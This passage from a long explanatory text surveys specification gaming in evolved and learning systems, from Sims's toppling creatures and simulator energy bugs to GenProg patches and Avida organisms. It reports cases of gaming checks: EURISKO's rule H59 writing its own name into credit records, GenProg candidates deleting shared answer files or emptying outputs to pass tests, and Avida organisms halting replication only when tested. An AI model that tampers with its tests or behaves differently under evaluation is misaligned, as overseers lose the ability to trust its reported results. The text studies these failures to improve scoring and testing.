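An obvious objection to novelty search is that there are too many ways to behave differently, and most are useless. The last row of the table supports this. With two walls gone, a robot could leave the maze and be rewarded for novelty by stopping at new places in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did no statistically better than the ordinary score.

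But a large number of possible behaviors was not enough to cause the problem. In the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by its position at 200 moments instead of one, which allows vastly more distinct behaviors. Novelty search still found the goal consistently, in about as many trials as before. They suggest this is because their algorithm starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so it tries simple behaviors before complicated ones. Walls also limited what a simple behavior could achieve in the closed maze, but not in the open one.

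A second objection is that the designer still has to decide which differences count as new behavior. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of difference must fit the task, just as a fitness function must. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, successful runs in the hard maze fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. Robots in distant parts of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, so a robot on the right route could get no credit for being somewhere new. Precision mattered less, since novelty search still worked when the program recorded only which quarter of the maze a robot ended up in.

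The final position was a convenient measure because the task was to reach a position. Choosing it reflected a person's judgment about which aspect of the behavior mattered, even though it contained no information about where the goal was. A designer who described the robots by average wheel speed would have had little reason to expect the same result.

The designer's judgment is also visible in a second experiment, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, robots evolved for novelty walked 4.04 meters on average, and robots evolved for distance walked 2.88 meters. Many of the distance runs got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at every second and squared its displacement from the start, to match the fitness function. Going from 4 to 5 meters therefore changed the description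 nine times as much as going from 0 to 1. This made robots that walked far likely to count as more novel, so the measure favored distance to some extent even though distance was not the objective.

Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution it has already found, because a slightly better version of a familiar behavior is hardly new. Lehman and Stanley suggest using an ordinary fitness function for the final tuning, or selecting for novelty and fitness together. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone reached the goal fastest, but the combination stopped closer to it.

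## Creatures and circuits that exploited their simulator or laboratory

Floreano and Mondada's 8,000 tests on a physical robot took 65 hours. Tests in a simulator are much faster, but any errors in its physics affect the score. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a well-known early example of evolution in a simulator, showed creatures made of blocks that had evolved to swim, walk, jump and follow a light.

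### Sims's falling creatures

Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. Each genome described a creature's blocks, the joints between them and a network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. A generation typically had 300 creatures, and 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. That is up to 30,000 tests, almost four times as many as were run on the Khepera robot, in less than a twentieth of the time.

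Lehman and colleagues report that Sims evolved creatures to move on land, with fitness measured as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them farther.

A rough calculation shows why height paid off. Suppose a stiff column tips over without slipping. Its center of mass starts above the base and ends up half the column's height to one side, so

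average speed = (height ÷ 2) ÷ 10 seconds

In a 10-second test, a column 2 meters tall scores 0.1 meters per second by falling over, and one 4 meters tall scores 0.2, without using a muscle. A mutation can easily make a block longer, while walking needs several joints to move in the right order. The column can fall only once, so its score would be a tenth as high in a 100-second test.

The physics was correct here, since a real column would fall the same way, so Sims changed the test. Before scoring each creature, the program turned off friction and muscle forces and let the creature settle until its center of mass stopped sinking. A creature that would topple on its own had therefore already fallen when scoring began. When Sims had pairs of creatures compete for a cube, he also made taller creatures start farther away so that they could not win by falling onto it.

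Sims took similar precautions when scoring swimming. He measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little, and gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, so that one good push at the start was not enough to score well.

### Energy from errors in the physics

Other creatures exploited faults in the simulator. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in steps. It holds velocity and acceleration at their starting values throughout each step.

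A weight on a spring shows how this creates energy. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity, h the length of a time step and ω a number that is larger for faster vibrations. The Euler method calculates the next position and velocity as

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

The energy of the weight and spring is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²)

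The spring's energy should stay constant, but it grows by a factor of 1 + h²ω² at every step. If one vibration takes 1,000 steps, the spring gains about 4% per vibration, which a designer might never notice. The gain is 48% at 100 steps, and at 10 steps the spring ends each vibration with 28 times the energy it had at the start. The method therefore worked well for ordinary movements but badly for fast twitching, which selection favored. Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and shortened the time step when necessary.

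The jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Some of the failures appear in "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes that Sims mentions alongside the original video.

Ready-made physics software did not remove the problem. Taylor and Massey repeated Sims's work on ordinary PCs with an off-the-shelf physics engine, and in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* they warned of deficiencies in such engines. In 2013 Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related fault while evolving soft robots. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator Cheney's group used saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer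 cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up with a strong force, and the creatures vibrated across the floor. Cheney's group added damping at the ground, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator set the time step.

These swimmers, jumpers and vibrating robots were reward hacking in a simple sense, because they used energy that no real water or floor would supply.

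### Krcah's two jumping scores

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump as high as possible, building on Sims's work but using a different simulator. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground. In some runs, however, a tall tower won without moving, because its center of gravity was already high.

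Krcah then changed the fitness function to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a tower that stood still scored zero. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, but Krcah saw that they did not jump. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

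The table below uses plausible measurements to compare these creatures under both of Krcah's scores and a third one.

| Creature | Highest center of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Greatest gap between the ground and the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Tower, 60 cm tall | 30 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole with a heavy head, 60 cm tall | 45 cm | 50 cm | About 0 cm |

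Krcah's second score relied on the block nearest the ground at the start staying nearest the ground. The third score uses whichever part of the creature is lowest at each moment, so turning upside down doesn't help. Sims had already scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part, but a creature thrown into the air by the collision error would still have earned that score in full.

William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' own well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The highest-scoring arrangement had all the atoms at a single point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results broke another physical law. Lehman and colleagues write that the physicists then ended the collaboration.

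### An aircraft brake with no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft on a carrier deck. In the simulation, an aircraft hooked onto a cable, and the software set the pressure on two drums that held the cable back. The aircraft had to stop quickly and smoothly, with little stress on the hook, the cable, the aircraft and the pilot.

Feldt expected this to take many generations, but almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. For example, a counter that holds whole numbers up to 65,535 would store 65,536 as 0 and 65,540 as 4. The simulator sometimes recorded no force on the aircraft, and the program earned a perfect score for a landing that would have torn the aircraft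 apart.

A programmer testing such a simulator tends to try reasonable values, which would never have reached the overflow, but the evolutionary algorithm kept any values that scored well, reasonable or not. Feldt then proposed using evolution to find software faults deliberately. Each candidate is a set of inputs to the program under test, and the fitness function rewards inputs that bring the program closer to failure. For example, an engineer looking for overflows could score each set of inputs by the largest number that appears during the calculation. Other researchers later recognized Feldt's proposals as early contributions to search-based software engineering, which applies search methods such as evolution to writing and testing programs.

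The same approach can find faults in a fitness function. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological measure as the score. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of angular rocks, which an expert said nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. The title of their 1999 paper calls evolutionary algorithms "fitness function debuggers". A person still has to recognize the fault. Feldt was suspicious because the results were too good, while Schoenauer's group was delighted with its high scores until the expert looked at the layouts.

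### Circuits that used their surroundings

Testing on real hardware avoids errors in simulated physics, but it makes everything in the laboratory part of the test, including things the designer hasn't thought of.

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip whose internal connections a computer can change. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that chip. When Thompson switched off elements that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. These elements apparently influenced the others through a subtle electromagnetic effect that a human designer would not have considered.

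In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. One evolved circuit produced a suitable output by working as a radio. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna and picked up a signal from nearby computers, and the circuit amplified it.

Whether these circuits count as reward hacking depends on what their designers wanted. Thompson's circuit told two kinds of signal apart, so it did the intended task in the laboratory. It would be useless as a design for a factory to copy, but Thompson's fitness function never tested it on a second chip. It is better described as a valid solution that works in a narrow range of conditions. Bird and Layzell's circuit is harder to defend as valid. An oscillator is supposed to generate its own signal, and this one passed on a signal from another source. Even in the room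 where it evolved, turning off the computers would have stopped it. It was therefore reward hacking, unless the designers wanted only an oscillating output in that room.

Ordinary devices also depend on their surroundings. A radio needs a transmitter, and a chip fails if it gets hot enough. Engineers therefore state the conditions in which a device has to work, but evolved designs often expose conditions that nobody thought to state. In one lens-design project, an evolved solution was twice as good as the two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably the best. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

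A simulator fault can also make a task harder without preventing evolution from solving it. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in midair. In one set of experiments, evolution took five times as long as before, and they discovered that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its target by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot around.

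A designer who wants a circuit to work elsewhere can test each candidate on several chips and at several temperatures, so that the score favors circuits that work in all those conditions. Thompson tried something like this in later work, and researchers who evolved robots in simulators found a similar solution.

### Noise and the reality gap

A controller that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot, a problem known as the reality gap. Rodney Brooks considered such failures nearly certain because real sensors give poor readings and real motors are hard to model. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random errors to a simulator could reduce these failures.

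They built a simulator of the Khepera robot from measurements of its wheels and sensors. The two tasks were to drive around an arena with four cylinders and to approach a lamp. For the first task they adapted the Khepera's wall-avoidance score and dropped the factor for obstacles, because a robot can't drive fast and straight in a crowded arena without avoiding obstacles. A run consisted of 1,000 tests, each with two trials of 20 simulated seconds. An obstacle-avoidance run took about 40 minutes on a workstation, compared with more than 11 hours on a real robot.

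Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers in a simulator with no noise, with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They did five runs for each task at each noise level, 30 in all, and then copied the controllers to the robot. They scored each controller out of 10 for how well it behaved in the simulator, and again for how closely the real robot's behavior matched. The table shows the average scores.

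| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behavior in the simulator | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Approaching a lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best results on both tasks, by both marks. But the researchers assigned the marks by their own judgment, and five runs are few when individual marks for the match ranged from 2 to 10. The individual failures are more informative because they show how a controller can depend on the wrong amount of noise.

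In the simulator without noise, one robot always turned exactly 90 degrees, which took it around the arena repeatedly and earned a high score. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this path and hit things because its controller ignored the sensors on one side.

With double noise, one robot went to the lamp almost perfectly in the simulator but was useless in reality. It had a light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator, random errors occasionally pushed both readings high enough at once to move the robot forward. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. The controller had come to depend on the extra noise, much as Sims's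 swimmers depended on the errors of the Euler method.

Simulating more noise than exists in reality is not always harmful. Seth, also at the University of Sussex, evolved a simulated Khepera to navigate home and found that high noise led to more complex behavior and could speed up evolution. This result applies to evolution in the simulator, not to how well the evolved behavior transfers to a real robot.

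### Simulating only what the robot needs

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, explained that doubling the noise had failed because the extra noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. Jakobi's remedy was to vary the noise level from one trial to the next, along with anything else in the simulator that a controller should not rely on.

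Suppose one controller uses a false feature of the simulator and scores 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Another ignores the feature and always scores 0.8. If the feature is always present, the first controller wins. If it is present in half of the trials, the first controller averages 0.5 and the second wins. Varying the feature in this way works only if each candidate gets enough trials to reveal any unreliability.

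Jakobi divided a simulator into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions between robot and environment that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The designer models these and varies them slightly between trials, so that controllers have to tolerate small errors in the model. Everything else is there only to make the simulator run, and the designer varies it so much that no controller can rely on it. If the designer varies the base set too much, no good controller evolves.

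This made it possible to use very crude simulators. In one experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward the same side at a T-junction. Its infrared sensors reached only about 8 centimeters, so almost everywhere in the maze their readings were the same as in an endless corridor. Jakobi's simulator, which had about 300 lines of code, modeled the corridor but did not model the junction accurately. Jakobi treated the sensor readings at the junction as something controllers should not rely on. In another experiment, controllers had to steer a robot with a camera toward a triangle rather than a square. In both experiments, controllers that were reliable in the simulator worked very robustly on the real robots.

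According to Jakobi, varying a false feature of a simulator between trials prevents controllers from exploiting it only if the different versions have nothing in common that a controller could use. Varying the length of the time step would not have been enough to stop Sims's swimmers, for instance, because the Euler method adds energy to a vibrating spring at any step length. Some trials would also have needed a method that loses energy.

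In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi applied the approach to a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. An accurate simulator would have had to calculate what happens when legs collide or the belly drags along the floor. Jakobi left this out because neither happens when a robot walks properly. The simulator even let a leg in the air contribute a little to the robot's speed. The lower the leg, the more its movement counted, so a robot went fastest by pressing down the legs that moved the right way and lifting the others. Penalties discouraged it from tipping over or dragging its belly.

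The simulator was wrong about most of the movements the robot could make, but those movements scored poorly. Good controllers evolved in about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours and would have taken more than 11 weeks on a real robot. Jakobi reports that the real robot then walked, turned away from objects and backed off when it hit something, but the paper has no measurements because the legs had no position sensors. Jakobi added no random variation in this case, since the simulator was accurate enough for proper walking and had few other features that evolution could exploit.

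Jakobi acknowledged that a minimal simulator limits evolution to what the designer put into the base set. Evolution in such a simulator cannot produce anything like Thompson's circuit, which used properties of the chip that nobody had thought of. The method also cannot correct a bad fitness function. Varying the friction or the sensor noise would not have stopped Sims's first creatures from falling over, because falling was a reliable way to score well.

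Robot learning researchers later adopted randomized simulation on a much larger scale. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random colors, lighting and camera positions, then used it to guide a real robot arm. They called the method "domain randomization". Researchers who train robots in simulators now routinely randomize friction, masses and sensor delays as well.

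## Programs that passed their tests without doing the job

Sims's creatures could exploit errors in the simulated physics but could not change how the computer calculated their score. A program that runs on the same computer as its test can sometimes change that calculation. An early example comes from EURISKO, an AI program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 onward.

### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

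EURISKO searched for new ideas in areas such as elementary mathematics, chip design and a war game. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalize it". The rules in Lenat's previous program were fixed, but EURISKO stored its rules in the same format as its other concepts, so rules could change other rules and write new ones (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*).

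Each concept or rule had a set of labeled entries. One was its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that the program raised or lowered with experience. Another, MyCreator, recorded who had typed the item in or which rule had produced it, so the program could credit rules for their discoveries.

One of the first rules EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see what the rule did so well. They monitored it and found that whenever another rule made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), gives a similar account. He writes that the rule looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and wrote its name into their MyCreator entries, but did nothing useful.

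The credit record was a good guide to a rule's usefulness only while a rule had to discover something to be named in it. H59 could add its own name to the record directly, so its worth went up when other rules did good work.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. This partly gave up the original idea that EURISKO could improve any part of itself. The meta-level also protected only the scoring code, so a rule could still have earned credit by producing conjectures that the program overrated.

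Lenat closely supervised EURISKO in its best-known project, designing a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Each morning he read the night's results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. EURISKO won in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent.

Many of the winning designs exploited loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admits that such tricks have little to do with real naval warfare. But he wanted to win the tournament under its rules, so for him they were valid solutions, whereas H59 did nothing he wanted. The organizers disagreed about the loopholes and changed the rules.

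The evidence for H59 is a short passage by Lenat and another by Johnson, whose source was Lenat. Neither includes the rule's code, and Lenat kept the program to himself. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer called White_Flame found the source code in an archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files were password-protected while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has published instructions in *EURISKO* for running the program on a modern computer. Researchers can now study how EURISKO assigned credit, but a new run might not produce H59 again.

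### How GenProg repairs a program

The same kind of problem appeared in ordinary software with GenProg, a tool for fixing bugs automatically. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced it. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg creates variants of the program, mainly by deleting, copying and moving existing code. The fitness function is the number of tests a variant passes. When a variant passes every test, GenProg reports the change as a repair, or patch.

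Most large programs already come with tests, so GenProg could work on real software without a formal description of what the software should do. But people write tests to catch mistakes that human programmers are likely to make, and the tests check only a tiny share of possible inputs.

### Three exploits and the holes in the tests

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's inventors, listed its failures in a 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, later retold several of them.

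In an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, GenProg had to repair a sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Given 3, 1 and 2, the original tests would have accepted even a single 5, but with this requirement only 1, 2, 3 would pass.

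In another project, the test compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files that all the candidates shared. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test treated the missing answers as a match, so the others got perfect scores too. Selection could then no longer favor better programs. Like H59, the candidate had changed data that its score depended on, and coding models have since tampered with their tests in similar ways. The test should have counted a missing file as a failure, and the candidates should not have had permission to delete the answers.

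The third exploit got around a limit on processor time that was meant to stop infinite loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed under the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. This case is less clear than the other two because neither account says which other tests the sleeping programs passed.

Some candidates interfered with the computer in ways unrelated to the score. Weimer lists programs that shut down the process that started them, and one group that sent developers so many emails that Amazon, which hosted the experiment, warned about spam.

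Lehman and colleagues report that better fitness functions or bans on certain behavior eventually led to working repairs. Weimer gives the example of a web server with a bug that affected POST requests, which send data to the server. The five tests only requested pages, so GenProg could pass them by removing support for POST requests. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

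Weimer also suggested asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. For example, a test that only checks that the output doesn't contain a forbidden word will accept a program that prints nothing.

### The audit of 2015

These exploits were easy to recognize once someone looked at the programs, but the wrong repairs in GenProg's published results were less obvious. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked GenProg's patches and those of two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

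A patch counted as plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the tests, and as correct if it really fixed the bug. GenProg had produced 414 patches for the 55 bugs, of which only 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The table counts bugs instead of patches.

| Tool | Bugs tried | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
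| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali, which only removes functionality | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The other 304 GenProg patches, all for the image library libtiff or the programming language PHP, gave a wrong output on at least one test input that they had supposedly passed. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means that no error occurred, and did not check the image.

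In PHP's case, the test script was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script that was supposed to detect it. GenProg then discarded the part of the result that recorded the crash and counted the rest as a pass. Weimer had described this fault in the 2013 talk, where GenProg's "fix" made the program always crash.

Most of the plausible patches were wrong because they disabled code instead of repairing it. Of the 110, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or making the program leave a function early. Typically, only one test used the buggy feature, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. In one case, libtiff had a faulty check against numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

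Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the other three tools. Running Kali on a whole set of bugs is like running Weimer's empty program on a single test, because both check whether a program can pass without doing the job. If a tool that can't write new code scores at least as well as the others, their scores are weak evidence that they can do more. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but its patches often point to the code that a programmer needs to change.

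### What happened when the tests improved

Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that the wrong patches would fail, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg found no patches, so the problem had changed from reward hacking to a failure to learn, in the terms used for Sutton and Barto's chess player.

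The paper suggests two explanations for why GenProg produced so few correct patches. One is that the kinds of changes it made could rarely produce one. A later tool could in principle have produced correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches. The other is that the fitness function gave evolution little guidance. For most of the bugs, only one test failed at the start, so a partly repaired variant scored no better than the original program. This is the bootstrap problem again, except that candidates start near the maximum score instead of at zero. The lack of guidance may also explain why RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

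In another 2015 study, GenProg co-inventor Claire Le Goues and three colleagues examined GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs. According to the summary in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), they did find that tests covering more of a program led to better patches. The two results are compatible, because a stronger test can help select a correct patch only if the tool can produce one.

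Repair tools that worked differently from GenProg had the same problem. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), researchers analyzed 84 patches by hand and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. Some of the patches came from Nopol, which constructs a patch from observations of the running program instead of evolving one.

### Held-out tests and the reply from GenProg's inventors

Researchers in program repair call a patch "overfitting" if it passes the tests without properly fixing the bug. One way to find such patches is to hold back some tests while the repair tool searches for a patch, then run the patch on those tests. For instance, a sorting program that returns an empty list would fail a held-out test that requires the full sorted list.

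A held-out test can miss the same failure as the original tests. If it also checks only the order of the numbers, the empty list passes again. And once researchers use a held-out test to choose among patches, it becomes part of the score. Researchers still call a patch that passes the available tests only plausible, for example in *ComPass* (2026), a paper on identifying correct patches.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's inventors, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, agree that tests describe only part of what a program should do. But they consider the usual standard of correctness, a comparison with the developer's own fix, "likely overly restrictive", because any bug can be fixed in many ways. One GenProg patch for the directory server OpenLDAP limited a label to values up to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 labels, so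 both versions behaved the same in practice.

They also argue that removing functionality can be acceptable. In their 2012 work, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. They replayed 12,000 old requests and found no statistically significant change in the responses. If an attack is under way and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used feature may be better than leaving the hole open.

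This is a good argument against treating every deletion as a failure, but it doesn't apply to the patches that gave wrong outputs on their own tests. Replaying old requests would also be a poor way to assess the libtiff patch, because ordinary images would seldom expose the missing check, while an attacker would look for one that did. Weimer had said in the 2013 talk that a repair can be no better than the weaker of the repair method and the tests.

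### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

A program can also pass a test by behaving differently there than it does elsewhere. Charles Ofria ran into this with Avida, a system in which small programs, called organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. Organisms can run faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks on the inputs they receive. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, describe the incident but give no measurements.

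Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. To separate this from the benefits of performing tasks, he wanted to stop mutations from speeding up replication. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents and left the others in the population.

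Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognized them. The system therefore let them through, and in the normal environment they replicated faster than their ancestors.

Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. Jakobi's remedy for simulators was similar: it varied anything that a controller should not rely on. Ofria's change helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, so one that did a task half of the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test.

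A 50% chance of passing was enough because the test came only once after each mutation, while the benefit lasted for generations. Suppose half the mutants with such a habit survive the test and then leave 20% more offspring per generation than their competitors. If there are no further mutations, they make up for the initial loss in about four generations, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Repeating the test would have caught more of them, but an organism that did the task less often would still have been more likely to pass.

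Ofria's successful fix was to stop using the separate environment and track replication rates along each line of descent in the normal one. The system removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors, so an organism could keep its measured rate low only by replicating slowly.

Lehman and colleagues compare the first group of organisms to animals that play dead in front of a predator. The comparison fits the behavior, but no organism had to know about the test or intend to deceive Ofria. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop copying itself when it receives the test inputs. The organism is no faster than its parent, so it passes. If those inputs are rare in the normal environment, the mutation barely slows its copying there. When a later mutation makes one of its descendants faster, that descendant also stops during the test and survives, while equally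 fast organisms without the first mutation are eliminated. Over many generations, the population fills with organisms that are fast in normal conditions and stop when tested.

The organisms that got past Ofria's first repair could not tell the test from the normal environment, because the inputs no longer differed. They performed their tasks at random in both, and selection still favored them because the test missed some of them each time.

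## Searching for a reward function: the experiments of Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg

Most designers in the earlier cases wrote a score, watched what the system did, and repaired the score by hand. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead had a computer try out thousands of reward functions, so they needed a separate way to judge the results. They separated two jobs that one reward function usually does: guiding the agent's learning and measuring how well the agent has done.

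Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then argued that a limited artificial agent often should not have the same goals as its designer. Sutton and Barto had advised against rewarding a chess program for captures. Sorg (2011), in the doctoral dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem*, suggests that a reward for taking the queen might still help. The designer should use that reward if the program wins more games with it than without it.

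### The optimal reward problem

The problem has four parts. There is an agent A, complete except for its reward function, and a set R of candidate reward functions. There is a distribution P of environments in which the agent may have to live. Finally, a fitness function F gives a score to h, the history of the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

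r* = arg max over r in R of the average of F(h), with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here M is an environment drawn from P, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the life of agent A in M when it learns from the reward r. The agent tries to maximize r and never receives F. Since F evaluates the whole life, early mistakes count, and a reward that leads to fast learning can score higher than one that leads to better behavior in the end.

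If R includes a reward that restates the score, the best candidate in R does, by definition, at least as well as that reward. The definition doesn't establish how much better the best candidate is or how to find it.

David Ackley and Michael Littman had explored a similar idea in 1991, with evolution replacing the designer. Their simulated creatures lived among plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each creature inherited a neural network that rated its situation, and during its life it learned to act in ways that raised the rating. A creature that learned bad habits from its ratings was likely to die before it left many descendants. According to the survey *Learning and evolution*, this approach is attractive because an animal's senses supply a great deal of information during its life but show only very indirectly how well it is doing, and evolution may be able to turn that information into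 a reward. Singh and colleagues cite Ackley and Littman's work as a forerunner that lacked a theoretical framework.

### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The main example in the 2009 paper takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, which gives 12 possible environments. The positions of the food and water stay the same throughout an agent's life but differ from one life to the next.

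The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. After a drink, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, and a thirsty agent can't eat. The score is the number of steps in a life of 75,000 on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking itself adds nothing to the score.

The agent learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers between −1 and 1 defined each reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations. This was the best one:

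| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent seldom earned the reward of 1.0, because it couldn't eat while thirsty and could earn this reward only if thirst returned just as it ate. The more important difference is in the top row, where a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty.

Singh and colleagues compared this reward function with two kinds that ignored thirst. The first gave a positive reward for being not hungry and zero otherwise, and it did very poorly. The second could use any two values for hungry and not hungry. It did better, but many reward functions beat it, all of which penalized thirst. A thirst penalty of 0.04 worked best, and only a narrow range around that value helped.

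The reward with zeros probably did so badly because it gave the agent little reason to explore. The agent's estimates started close to zero, so a small negative reward for being hungry makes them too high. This encourages exploration, as Wiewiora had noted.

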